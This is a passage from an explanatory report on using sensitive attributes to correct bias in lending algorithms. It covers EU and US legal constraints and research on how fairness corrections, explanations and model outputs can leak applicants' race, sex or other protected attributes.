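| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | Analysts can often show this | A group-blind method might correct the bias without the attribute |
| Limits on re-use, and strong security such as pseudonymisation | Analysts can work with coded records | The lender must link the attribute to an identifiable decision |
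| Controlled access for authorised people only | A few analysts | Staff who run the service or handle appeals |
| No transmission to other parties or access by them | The data can stay in one place | Outside hosting may break this condition |
| Deletion after correction of the bias, or at the end of the retention period if sooner | The end of the project | Every new application brings new data |

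Both uses can meet the remaining condition, which is to record why the processing was strictly necessary.

The deletion condition does not quite rule out live use. A lender could argue that it corrects the bias in one application at a time and deletes the attribute after each decision. But it would then be collecting the attribute continuously, under a permission that applies only "exceptionally". Van Bekkum believes the limits in the old Article 10(5) were meant to prevent continuous use, and the preamble to the new regulation keeps the same conditions and safeguards. The EU's highest court has also interpreted strict necessity as requiring the least intrusive measure that would achieve the aim.

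Article 4a is probably best read as allowing a deployer to measure bias in a running system and use the results to correct it, but not to ask every applicant for their ethnicity indefinitely. The EDPB and the European Commission planned joint guidelines for 2026 on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together, which could help settle the point.

A lender that wins this argument faces two more obstacles. The first is Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people. Such decisions may use special categories of personal data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and only with suitable safeguards. The second is discrimination law. Kilbertus and colleagues describe direct discrimination as treating people differently because of their sensitive attributes when everything else is equal. The correction does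 this when it gives different chances to two applicants who differ only in the sensitive attribute. European courts assess discrimination case by case, and *Co-designing for Compliance* warns that they may find a system discriminatory even if it satisfies a fairness metric.

A separate Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR itself, was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

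### American credit law

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 9, but its credit law is stricter than European law about using race and sex in decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds including race, religion, national origin and sex. Regulation B, which implements the act, generally prohibits lenders from asking applicants about these characteristics or considering them in a credit decision.

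If the groups in the worked example were racial, the correction would therefore conflict with the law both when the lender asked for the applicant's race and when it used the answer. The exceptions for collecting data do not permit this use. For example, a mortgage lender has to ask about race for monitoring, but it may not use the answer to decide the loan.

In small business lending, Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires lenders to ask whether a business that applies for credit is owned by women or members of minorities. They must keep the answers separate from the application and, where feasible, hide them from the people who decide it. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, issued a revised rule under this section in 2026, and lenders have to comply from January 2028. Lenders collect the attribute for monitoring, and the law tries to keep it out of the credit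 decision, whereas a group-aware rule uses it to make that decision.

Special purpose credit programs were the closest thing to a lawful group-aware rule. They let lenders offer credit to groups that would otherwise struggle to get it, and ask applicants for the characteristics that determine eligibility. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, prohibits or restricts programs that target customers by characteristics such as race, sex or religion, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*. NCLC, a consumer law organisation critical of the rule, concludes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that it practically eliminates such programs at for-profit lenders.

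The same rule also weakened the legal reason for correcting a model. Until then, a lender could be liable for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking policy disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The regulator will no longer use statistical analysis of disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). It is unclear whether courts will accept the regulator's interpretation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. For now, American lenders have less reason to look for unequal results, and they are still not allowed to use race to correct them.

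### Whether a ban on collection hides discrimination

Rules against collecting sensitive data protect privacy, but they can also make discrimination harder to discover. Van Bekkum illustrates this with a government agency that looks for fraud among students who receive grants. Its system uses the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' home. The system doesn't use ethnicity directly, but any of these variables, alone or combined, could be closely correlated with it. The agency cannot check for such a correlation without knowing the ethnicity of at least some students. The example comes from a real audit in the Netherlands, in which the auditors lacked this information and had to test for differences between other, unprotected groups.

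Another Dutch case shows that the law can require a company to correct discrimination without permitting it to use the sensitive data needed to do so. In 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that the dating app Breeze may and must adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. But the AI Act's original permission to use such data covered only high-risk systems, which do not include dating apps. Article 4a now extends to other systems, so it may remove this obstacle.

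The EDPB and EDPS accept that, although processing sensitive data creates risks for the people in the dataset, uncorrected bias may create a wider risk for everyone the system later assesses. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* sets out the objections that stored data can leak or lead to further stigmatization, that organisations could abuse an exception, and that having the data does not guarantee that anyone can build a system free of discrimination.

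The argument against a ban is strong for audits, where the alternative is not knowing whether a system discriminates. But the student grant agency could test its three factors on a sample of students, find that one is a proxy for ethnicity and remove it, without asking later students about their ethnicity.

The argument extends to live decisions only if an organisation finds a disparity it cannot reduce any other way. A bank that buys yes-or-no decisions from a vendor can be in this position. If the law prevents the bank from using the attribute, it has to persuade the vendor to retrain the model or find a different one.

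## What a group-aware decision reveals about a person

A lender can encrypt the sensitive attribute, restrict access to it and delete it on time, yet still disclose it through lending decisions. Premise 3 of the privacy argument is that decisions that depend on the attribute carry information about it, and premise 4 is that someone can extract that information. Whether these premises hold in a given case depends heavily on what the observer already knows.

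### Conditional leakage

Even a group-blind decision can say something about a person's group. The uncorrected model in the first lending example approved 62% of group 0 and 36% of group 1. With groups of equal size, an approval raises the chance that an applicant belongs to group 0 from 50% to 63%, although the lender may never have asked. To isolate what using the attribute adds, we can take an observer who already knows the applicant's features X and ask what the decision D tells this observer about A. The answer is the conditional leakage, which information theory calls conditional mutual information:

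I(A; D | X) = Σₓ Pr(x) Σₐ Pr(a | x) Σ_d Pr(d | x, a) · log₂ [Pr(d | x, a) / Pr(d | x)].

The fraction compares the probability of decision d for a member of group a with features x with the probability of d for anyone with features x. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

For a group-blind rule, the leakage is zero. Such a rule has the form D = h(X, U), where U is a random number unrelated to the person's group or features. Once x is fixed, the decision for a new applicant depends only on U, which has the same distribution in every group. Therefore

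Pr(d | x, a) = Pr(h(x, U) = d) = Pr(d | x).

Every fraction equals 1, so every logarithm is 0. This holds even if the developer used A heavily in training, because the function h was already fixed when the applicant arrived. But U must be independent of A. A lender that generated its "random" numbers from applicants' surnames could leak ethnicity through them.

If people with features x include members of both groups, the rule may give the two groups different chances of approval. In that case, the sum over groups and decisions for that x is an average distance between probability distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). This distance is zero only if the distributions are identical, so the leakage is positive. If the features already determine the group, there is no leakage, because the decision reveals nothing more about the group.

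For a single observer, Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The odds that the person belongs to group 1 rather than group 2 are multiplied by

Pr(d | x, group 1) / Pr(d | x, group 2).

If a decision is impossible in group 2 but possible in group 1, this ratio is infinite, and the observer becomes certain.

### One sixth of group 1

The correction in the worked example creates exactly this situation. The base classifier accepts 500 of the 1,000 people in group 1 and 400 of the 1,000 in group 2. The correction then rejects 26.7% of the accepted people in group 1, accepts 6.7% of the rejected people there, and leaves group 2 alone. An observer who knows both the base decision and the final one can sort people as follows:

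| Base decision | Final decision | People in group 1 | People in group 2 | Chance of group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 367 | 400 | 48% |
| Accept | Reject | 133 | 0 | 100% |
| Reject | Accept | 33 | 0 | 100% |
| Reject | Reject | 467 | 600 | 44% |

Whenever the two decisions differ, the person is in group 1. This exposes about 167 people, or one sixth of the group, and the observer learns little about everyone else.

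An observer who sees only the final decision learns nothing about the person's group. The lender accepts 400 people in each group, so the chance that a person belongs to group 1 is 50% whether they are accepted or rejected. Finding out later whether the person deserved a positive decision does not help either, because the accepted people in each group include 300 who are deserving and 100 who are not. The decisions satisfy equalized odds and, since half of each group is deserving, demographic parity.

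These results are compatible because the fairness criteria compare totals that don't include the base decision. The base classifier accepts 100 more people in group 1 than in group 2, and the correction removes this surplus by reversing decisions in group 1 only. The surplus and the reversals cancel out in the final totals, but someone who has the base decisions can see each reversal. The base decision alone carries 0.007 bits about the group and the final decision alone carries none, but together they carry 0.090 bits.

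Given the base decision, the final decision therefore leaks 0.083 bits about a person's group, compared with about one bit for knowing the group outright. This figure is an average over 2,000 people, and it combines certainty about 167 of them with very little information about the other 1,833. Mutual information is therefore a good test of whether a rule leaks, but it doesn't reliably show how much the rule can harm one person.

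When an observer sees only a person's final decision, the protection of that person's group membership also depends on equal base rates. In the first lending example, where 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 would repay, the corrected approval rates were 49.6% and 42.4%, so an approval lowers the probability that the applicant is in group 1 from 50% to 46%. The correction reversed approvals only in group 0 and rejections only in group 1. An observer who also had the base decisions could therefore infer the group membership of everyone whose decision was reversed, 124 people in group 0 and 64 in group 1.

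### Who could know the base decision

Some insiders can read the classifier's output in the logs or in appeals files. Many of them can also see the attribute there, so they learn nothing new from the decision. The leak matters for staff whom the lender has deliberately denied access to the attribute. An analyst who can see model outputs and loan outcomes, but not group membership, could recover part of that missing information by comparing the two. Restricting access to the attribute is therefore not enough if many people can read both the outputs and the outcomes.

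A vendor that supplies the base decisions knows what its model decided. If the lender reports its final decisions back, for example so that the vendor can retrain the model, the vendor can also identify the reversals, even if it never receives the attribute.

An outsider, such as a competing lender that buys from the same vendor or has trained on similar data, might have a similar model. Suppose this model agrees with the base classifier for 90% of people, and the disagreements are equally common in both groups and unrelated to the correction. If the similar model accepts someone whom the lender rejects, the chance that this person is in group 1 is 74%. If it rejects someone whom the lender accepts, the chance is 63%. The outsider can therefore make a reasonable guess about the person's group, but cannot be certain of it as they could with an exact copy.

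A lender can also reveal this information by telling applicants their scores. In an example with patients, Fairlearn's threshold tool flagged every man with a certain score but only some of the women with it. Anyone who knows that a patient had this score and was not flagged can conclude that the patient is a woman.

Repeated applications increase the exposure if the lender draws a new random number each time. A person in group 1 whom the base classifier accepts three times has a 61% chance of at least one reversal. The lender can prevent this by drawing once per person and reusing the result, but it must then store another record.

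The simplest remedy is to hide the scores and base decisions. Outsiders then see only the final decision, which reveals nothing by itself in the worked example. But someone who knows an applicant's income and credit history may be able to guess the base decision, much as the owner of a similar model can.

The lender can also change the rule, but removing the randomness does not help. Suppose it accepted scores above 0.5 in group 1 and above 0.4 in group 2. An observer who knew that someone had scored 0.45 could tell their group from the decision, since only a member of group 2 would be accepted with that score. Fixed thresholds expose the group of everyone whose score lies between them, and of nobody else.

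More randomness makes a reversal less revealing but lowers accuracy. Suppose the lender also reverses one in ten acceptances and one in twenty rejections in group 2. To preserve equalized odds, it must raise the reversal rates in group 1 to 32.7% of acceptances and 10.7% of rejections. Reversals now occur in both groups, so a person who loses an acceptance has an 80% chance of being in group 1, and a person who gains one has a 64% chance. Accuracy falls from 70% to 67% in both groups. Noise in the attribute itself can similarly limit what any observer learns.

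### Inferring an attribute that a model takes as input

Researchers have studied the extraction of sensitive attributes since at least 2014. The attacker they study usually has access to a model that takes the attribute as an input, and knows the person's other features and the true outcome. The attacker then looks for the attribute value that best fits this information, rather than watching a correction reverse a decision.

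In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues examined a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin from a patient's medical background and variants of two genes. Their attacker knew the patient's background and stable dose (the dose a clinic settles on after weeks of blood tests) and tried to infer the genetic variants. The attack runs each possible patient record through the model and gives more weight to records that are common and whose predicted dose is close to the patient's stable dose. It then picks the variant whose records have the greatest total weight.

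The dosing model was trained on the records of 2,644 patients, with another 853 kept for testing. The attack identified a genetic variant correctly in up to 58% of cases, compared with 36% for a guess based on how common each variant is. A model trained specifically to predict the variant did only about 5 percentage points better than the attack. The attack was about 4 points more accurate for patients whose records were used to train the dosing model than for others. Most of the attack's success therefore came from the general relationship between genes and dose, which also holds for new patients.

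Differentially private training stopped the attack when ε was 1 or less. In simulated clinical trials, however, private models with ε of 5 or less raised the risk of death and other bad outcomes to as much as 1.26 times the risk under standard fixed dosing.

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, measure only the part of the risk that is specific to the training data. Their "attribute advantage" is an attacker's success on people in the training set relative to success on the general population. They show that this advantage can arise from overfitting, when a model performs better on its training data than on new data. It also depends on the attribute's influence, or how much changing the attribute alters the model's output. The advantage is greatest when overfitting and influence are in balance, and it disappears as influence becomes very large, however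 much the model overfits.

This measure is suited to deciding whether people should let a developer train on their data, but not whether applicants should state their group at prediction time. An attack that recovered every applicant's attribute, whether or not the applicant was in the training set, would have an attribute advantage of zero.

In *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*, Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues (2022) simplified the attack and tested it on decision trees and neural networks. Their attacker tries every value of the attribute and keeps the one for which the model predicts the person's known outcome. If several values work, the attacker chooses the one with the highest confidence score. A second version needs only the model's predictions, not its confidence scores. Both versions worked as well on people outside the training set as on people in it.

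Some people were much easier targets than others. In a test on 331 survey respondents, the model predicted how they liked their steak, and the sensitive attribute was age group. For 75 of them, only one age group led to the correct prediction. The second version of the attack correctly inferred the age group of 96% of these people, compared with 40% of all 331 and 28% for always guessing the most common age group. However, the model had trained on everyone in the test and may have memorized many of them.

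In the Adult census data, the attack on a neural network inferred marital status correctly for 85.9% of women and 62.4% of men. It may have relied mostly on income. Detailed counts for a decision tree, on which the attack performed very similarly, show that it labelled nearly everyone with a high income as married and nearly everyone else as single, and was right for 70.1% of people. Someone applying that rule without the model would have been right almost exactly as often. The rule also works best in groups where most low earners are single, which may explain why the attack was more accurate for women than for men.

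### The imputation objection

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, turned this doubt into a general test. An attack should count as a leak from the model only if it does better than an attacker could with the same background data but no access to the model. They trained models on 50,000 records each from a new census dataset of 1.7 million people and a Texas hospital dataset of 925,000 patient records. For imputation, the comparison without model access, they trained a neural network to predict the missing attribute from the other features. The table shows how often each method guessed correctly.

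| Method | Gender, census | Race, census | Gender, hospital | Ethnicity, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most common value | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation without the model | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Attack by Yeom and colleagues | 57% | 65% | 57% | 58% |
| Confidence-based attack by Mehnaz and colleagues | 63% | 6% | 59% | 60% |
| Model confidence combined with imputation | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

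Except for gender in the census data, the two published attacks did worse than imputation, and in most cases worse than always guessing the most common value. Most of the best method's success came from the imputation it included. Jayaraman and Evans conclude that attackers who can only query a model rarely learn anything they could not learn without the model.

In experiments, the model was more useful to an attacker when the attacker had little background data and when the attacker could inspect the model's internal workings. One test involved picking the 100 hospital patients most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000, of whom about 28% were Hispanic. With 5,000 background records, about 62% of the picks made by imputation were correct, compared with about 64% for an attack that read the activity of individual neurons. With only 50 records, imputation fell to 24%, while the neuron attack still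 reached 50%. A vendor or an insider could carry out the neuron attack, but not an ordinary customer.

The neuron attack did not depend on a person's presence in the training data either. Neither retraining the model without the most vulnerable records nor training it with differential privacy did much to reduce the attack's success. The model had learned a pattern about the population, and differential privacy is designed to preserve such patterns. In the warfarin study, a small ε probably stopped the attack because the noise was strong enough to obscure the pattern, which would also explain the worse doses.

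The objection is strong against most of the earlier attack experiments, but it does not apply to the leak in the worked example. Imputation estimates the group from the features, and conditional leakage measures only what the decision adds to that estimate. The attackers in those experiments also entered hypothetical values of the attribute. A lender with a group-aware rule uses the applicant's real value, so its decision can reveal information that background data would not provide.

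A study that reported average accuracy might miss this leak. In the worked example, an observer who knows only the base decisions can guess the group correctly for 55% of people. Adding the final decisions raises this to only 58%, even though the observer is now certain about one sixth of group 1.

### Groups that are far more exposed than the average

Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, make a similar point in reply to the imputation objection. An attack that performs poorly on a whole dataset can still perform well on certain groups, and an attacker who can identify those groups can concentrate on them. They call this difference in performance disparate vulnerability.

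In the experiments, the privacy risk comes mainly from the correlation between the sensitive attribute and the outcome. If marital status is strongly related to income in one occupation, the confidence of a model trained on this data changes sharply when someone changes "married" to "single" in a record from that occupation. An attacker can measure this effect for each group without knowing anyone's true marital status, then target the groups where it is largest.

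Kabir and colleagues also dispute how Jayaraman and Evans use imputation as a baseline. "Ideal" imputation uses background data with the same distribution as the training data, which a real attacker could rarely obtain. "Practical" imputation uses data from a somewhat different population. The next table compares both with the label-only attack by Mehnaz and colleagues, first on all records and then on the 10% that each method rates most exposed. The inferred attribute was marital status in the two census datasets and sex in the hospital data.

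| Data | Attack using the model | Ideal imputation | Practical imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 census | 61.2% → 72.9% | 65.4% → 67.3% | 63.0% → 64.2% |
| Texas hospitals | 61.5% → 69.7% | 59.3% → 66.8% | 51.6% → 49.0% |
| Adult | 70.6% → 81.7% | 74.5% → 81.5% | 65.1% → 65.2% |

Accuracy on Adult reached 86.8% when the attacker selected the tenth by combining occupation, type of employer, race and sex, compared with 77.9% for ideal imputation.

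The Adult results are the most informative because the records were not sampled to vary the correlation. In the 2019 census and hospital data, Kabir and colleagues sampled the records so that the correlation varied in regular steps, from 0 to 0.5 in strength across states and from 0 to 0.45 across types of patient. These experiments show that an attacker can find exposed groups where they exist, but they don't show how common such groups are. On Adult, the attack did no better than ideal imputation when it selected people by occupation alone, and was clearly ahead only when it used the combination of attributes.

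Even that lead is hard to interpret, because each method selected its own target group. If 85% of the people in a group are married, always guessing "married" is 85% accurate, and the study does not report this baseline for the targeted groups. The reply shows that average accuracy can hide serious exposure, but it gives weaker evidence that the model, rather than the make-up of the group, causes that exposure.

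Resampling the training data so that the correlation was equally weak in every group reduced the exposure. In the 2019 census data, the attack's accuracy on the most vulnerable state fell from 73.8% to 62.9%. Resampling protects against attacks that exploit a learned correlation, but it would not protect the people in group 1 whose decisions the lender reverses, because their exposure comes from the correction rather than the training data.

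### Leakage through explanations

A lender may also publish an explanation of the decision. Many explanation tools score each input by how much it contributed to the prediction. If the sensitive attribute is an input, its score can reveal its value. One common method takes the difference between the person's value for each input and the average value, and multiplies it by the model's sensitivity to that input. If men are coded as 1 and women as 0, men are above the average and women are below it, so their scores for sex will usually have opposite signs.

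Duddu and Boutet (2022) tested whether explanations of a model's predictions reveal a person's race or sex in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, using four datasets and four explanation methods. They trained a neural network on 70% of each dataset. They then trained a second model on half of the remainder to infer race or sex from an explanation, and tested it on the other half. The explained predictions used each person's real attribute, so this design is closer to a live group-aware system than the experiments with hypothetical values.

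Duddu and Boutet measured the attack's success with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive guesses that are correct with the share of positive cases the attacker finds. A perfect attack scores 1. When the attribute was an input, the average score was 0.92 for race and 0.88 for sex. An attack using only the attribute's own explanation score reached 0.90 for race and 0.83 for sex. When the attribute was not an input, the averages were 0.83 and 0.77. They conclude from this that leaving the attribute out does not prevent the attack.

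That conclusion is doubtful, because an attacker who always guesses the more common value can get a high F1 score. *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022) gives the shares of men and white people for two of the datasets, so this baseline can be calculated for them. The table also includes an attack that uses only predictions, developed in *DIKAIOS* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022) to audit models trained for fairness. The ranges in the table cover the four explanation methods.

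| Attribute and data | Always guess the more common value | Explanation, attribute not an input | Prediction only, attribute an input | Explanation, attribute an input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, COMPAS | 0.68 | 0.63–0.65 | 0.69 | 0.95–1.00 |
| Sex, COMPAS | 0.90 | 0.86–0.89 | 0.89 | 0.95–0.99 |
| Race, Adult | 0.95 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.91 | 0.95–0.97 |
| Sex, Adult | 0.81 | 0.82–0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91–0.96 |

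When models did not use the attribute as an input, their explanations revealed little or nothing beyond the baseline. Predictions alone also revealed little or nothing more, even when the models used the attribute. Explanations from models that used the attribute revealed more, most clearly for race in the COMPAS criminal records, where the score rose from about 0.65 to nearly 1. For these two datasets, then, the extra risk of a group-aware model came almost entirely from publishing explanations. However, the models were ordinary classifiers, without a correction that reverses decisions in one group.

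A random correction that depends on group makes decisions even harder to explain. Suppose the base classifier accepts a woman in group 1, the random draw rejects her, and the lender writes to explain why. To be truthful, the lender would have to mention the correction, which would disclose her group to anyone else who reads the letter. Describing only the base classifier would keep her group private, but it wouldn't explain the rejection, because that classifier accepted her.

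## Whether fairness constraints hide or expose the attribute

Researchers disagree about whether making a model fair hides or exposes people's sensitive attributes. Aalmoes and colleagues argue that it hides them, because if a model's outputs look the same for two groups, an attacker cannot use those outputs to tell the groups apart. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction*, conclude the opposite, because an attacker who knows that a model is fair can use this to infer who belongs to which group. Both results hold for the attackers studied, but those attackers have very different knowledge.

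### How much a decision reveals on its own

Aalmoes and colleagues measure an attack by its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of each group that the attacker identifies correctly. Random guessing scores 50%, and so does always naming the larger group. For yes-or-no decisions, they prove that

best balanced accuracy = ½ · (1 + demographic parity gap),

where the gap is the difference between the two groups' approval rates. To see why, let q₀ and q₁ be the approval rates in groups 0 and 1. An attacker who sees only the decision has four possible strategies:

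- Two strategies ignore the decision and always name the same group. They are right about everyone in one group and nobody in the other, so each scores ½.
- The third names group 1 after an approval and group 0 after a rejection. It is right about a share q₁ of group 1 and a share 1 − q₀ of group 0, so it scores ½ · (1 + q₁ − q₀).
- The fourth does the reverse and scores ½ · (1 + q₀ − q₁).

The better of the last two strategies scores ½ · (1 + |q₁ − q₀|), which is at least ½. Choosing between strategies at random averages their scores, so it cannot beat the best one.

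In the first lending example, the uncorrected model approved 62% of group 0 and 36% of group 1. An attacker who guesses group 0 after every approval and group 1 after every denial is right about 62% of group 0 and 64% of group 1. The attacker's balanced accuracy is therefore 63%, or ½ · (1 + 0.26), where 0.26 is the gap in approval rates. If the approval rates were equal, no attacker who saw only the decision could exceed 50% balanced accuracy.

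A model that outputs a score gives an attacker more information than one that outputs only a yes-or-no decision. Aalmoes and colleagues prove that the accuracy of attacks on the score stays at 50% only if the scores have the same distribution in both groups. This condition is stricter than demographic parity, because two groups can have the same share of scores above one threshold and still have different score distributions.

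They tested these results on four datasets. The models did not take race or sex as an input, and the attacks targeted people who were not in the models' training data. The table shows the attacks' balanced accuracy before any fairness constraint was applied.

| Data | Prediction | Records | Race, from decision | Sex, from decision | Race, from score | Sex, from score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
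| Census | High income | 30,940 | 56% | 58% | 61% | 68% |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | 6,172 | 62% | 57% | 62% | 57% |
| MEPS (patient survey) | High use of medical care | 15,830 | 53% | 55% | 60% | 62% |
| LFW (face photographs) | Age over 35 | 8,212 | 61% | 78% | 61% | 79% |

The reductions method with a demographic parity constraint brought the attack on decisions down to about 50%, and adversarial debiasing did the same for the attack on scores. The defences also worked when the model was trained on census records from Alabama and the attacker used records from another state, whose population differed.

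The reductions method protected the attribute but cut the model's accuracy by 15% on the census data and by 5% on MEPS. Adversarial debiasing also made the models less accurate. Lower accuracy itself reduces leakage somewhat, since a model that approved people at random would reveal nothing about anyone.

### Why equalized odds protects less

Equalized odds gives both groups the same true positive rate T and false positive rate F, but their approval rates can still differ if different shares of the groups, p₀ and p₁, deserve approval. The demographic parity gap is |p₀ − p₁| · |T − F|, so the best attack scores

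½ · (1 + |p₀ − p₁| · |T − F|).

In the lending example, 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 would repay, and the correction sets T to 64% and F to 28%. The best attack's accuracy is therefore ½ · (1 + 0.2 · 0.36), or 53.6%, which is well below the original 63% but above chance.

The attack's accuracy falls to 50% only if the groups deserve approval equally often or the model's decisions are unrelated to the outcome. Aalmoes and colleagues prove this and found neither condition realistic. In their three datasets other than the photographs, the rates at which the two groups deserved approval, p₀ and p₁, differed by 0.05 to 0.27. With a difference of 0.27, even a perfect predictor, which satisfies equalized odds, would let an attacker reach 63.5% accuracy.

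They conclude that equalized odds reduces the risk without removing it. Equalized odds can also increase the risk, because a model that satisfies demographic parity usually has to violate it to meet equalized odds.

### What the bound leaves out

The proof does not depend on how the rule makes decisions, so it also covers group-aware rules. In the worked example with groups 1 and 2, the final acceptance rates are equal, so an attacker who sees only the final decision cannot guess a person's group with more than 50% accuracy.

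An attacker who also knows the base classifier's decision can do better, because the theorem then applies separately to the people the classifier accepts and the people it rejects. Among those the base classifier accepts, the correction accepts 73.3% of group 1 and everyone in group 2. The gap is 26.7 percentage points, so the best attack has a balanced accuracy of 63.3%. Among those the base classifier rejects, the gap is 6.7 points and the best attack has a balanced accuracy of 53.3%.

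Demographic parity limits the gap in outcomes between whole groups, but not between people from different groups who have the same features. A group-aware rule can close the gap between groups by treating such people differently. The models that Aalmoes and colleagues tested were group-blind, so their conditional leakage was already zero without the fairness constraint. The constraint protected people only from observers who did not know their features, such as a neighbour who hears that someone was refused a loan.

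### Comparing a fair model with its predecessor

A fair model often replaces an unfair one, and an attacker may have outputs from both. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, using neural networks that classify photographs of faces. They trained each network on data in which one group outnumbered the other nine to one, then made a fairer version by blending training examples. The table shows how often an attacker correctly inferred the attribute from the models' prediction scores.

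| Photographs | Prediction | Attribute | Original model only | Fair model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Smiling | Gender | 56.5% | 47.5% | 75.2% |
| CelebA | Smiling | Heavy makeup | 57.1% | 51.1% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | Smiling | Wavy hair | 54.2% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
| UTKFace | Race | Gender | 66.0% | 57.0% | 77.3% |
| UTKFace | Gender | Race | 56.9% | 52.0% | 64.3% |
| FairFace | Race | Gender | 51.9% | 49.6% | 53.4% |
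| FairFace | Gender | Race | 61.0% | 51.7% | 65.7% |

In all seven tests, the fair model alone was harder to attack than the original, which agrees with the results of Aalmoes and colleagues. An attacker with both models' scores always did better than one with only the original model's scores, by 1.5 to 18.7 percentage points.

The fairness constraint gave much less protection against an attacker who could read the models' internal features. In the CelebA photographs, this attacker inferred gender correctly 83.4% of the time using the original model, 82.9% using the fair one and 87.6% using both. Fair training had made the scores more alike across groups, but the network still represented gender internally.

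An attacker could obtain both sets of scores by using an online service before and after its owner corrects its bias. Tian and colleagues suggest that an attacker could even report the bias to prompt the correction. Withdrawing the old model prevents new comparisons, but it does not help if the attacker has saved the earlier scores. Differentially private training weakened the attack but also made the model less accurate.

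It is less clear that fairness is what helps the attacker. Two models can reveal more than one whatever the purpose of the second, and the study has no comparison with a pair of ordinary models. Tian and colleagues did find that the attack improved as the fair model's error rates became more equal. But in a series of tests with different imbalances in the training data, the attack depended little on how much the constraint had achieved:

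| Share of the larger group | Error-rate gap, original model | Error-rate gap, fair model | Attack with both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 31.0 points | 9.2 points | 79.4% |
| 90% | 21.7 points | 5.6 points | 78.9% |
| 80% | 12.4 points | 4.1 points | 75.3% |
| 70% | 4.8 points | 2.7 points | 75.3% |

The imputation objection also applies here. The attacker has to submit a photograph to get a score, and could usually guess the person's gender by looking at it. Both models compute their scores from the photograph alone, so the scores cannot contain any information about a new person that is not in the photograph. The attack would matter more if a company received two sets of scores without the photographs.

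The same comparison is more serious when a lender adds a group-aware correction to an existing model, because the model's old decisions are then equivalent to the base decisions in the worked example. Anyone who kept those old decisions could identify the people whose results the correction reversed, if those people's features and the underlying model had not changed.

### Using fairness to reconstruct training records

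Ferry and colleagues study an attack that tries to infer the sensitive attribute of each person in the training data. The attacker knows each person's other features, true outcome and predicted outcome. The attacker also has a separate set of records that includes the attribute, and uses it to train a model that predicts each person's attribute with a confidence score.

The attacker then corrects these guesses, knowing that the target model is fair. Suppose a model satisfies demographic parity and approved 50 of 100 people. The attacker's first guess puts 50 people in each group, with 30 approvals in group 1 and 20 in group 2. These guesses cannot all be right, because the approval rates would be 60% and 40%. At least ten have to change. The attacker can move approved people from group 1 to group 2, or rejected people from group 2 to group 1, and chooses the changes that reduce total confidence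 the least. If the least confident guesses are more likely to be wrong, the corrected guesses will usually be more accurate.

In practice, fairness constraints usually allow a small difference between groups, so the attack stops when the difference between the guessed groups is within that limit. It applies the correction only to people whose true outcome was positive for equal opportunity, and separately to people with positive and negative true outcomes for equalized odds.

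Ferry and colleagues used the Adult census data and two larger Texas datasets from the American Community Survey. They repeated each experiment 100 times. The table shows the share of attributes the attacker got right when the target used Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer with demographic parity.

| Data and attribute | From features and true outcomes | With the model's decisions | With decisions and the fairness correction |
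|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 80.8% | 81.4% | 85.8% |
| Public health insurance, age group | 86.1% | 86.0% | 87.5% |
| Income, race | 69.0% | 71.5% | 76.4% |

Knowing that the model was fair therefore added between 1.5 and 4.9 percentage points. With the reductions method, the gain reached about six points when the constraint was tight and shrank as it loosened. Equal opportunity helped the attacker much less (by under half a point with ThresholdOptimizer) because relatively few people in these datasets had positive outcomes.

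Keeping the fairness criterion secret provided little protection. The attacker could measure the model's fairness on the separate records and assume that the training data looked similar. When the true constraint was demographic parity, this reduced the attacker's final accuracy by at most one point. Ferry and colleagues argue that differential privacy does not remove the problem either, because the correction relies on statistics about whole groups.

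Demographic parity thus gives the strongest protection in the study by Aalmoes and colleagues but often helps the attacker most here, because the two attackers have different additional knowledge. One decision from a model with equal approval rates reveals nothing about a person's group, but an attacker with thousands of decisions and a good first guess about everyone's group can check whether the guesses are consistent with equal rates.

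The attacker must know the features and decisions of a large batch of people, but the attack's logic doesn't require those people to be in the training data. A vendor that processed a year's applications could in principle attack those applicants in the same way, if the decisions were also roughly fair for them. This condition could hold in practice, because with ThresholdOptimizer the groups' approval rates on new records stayed within about half a percentage point of each other in all three datasets.

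### Other secrets in the training data

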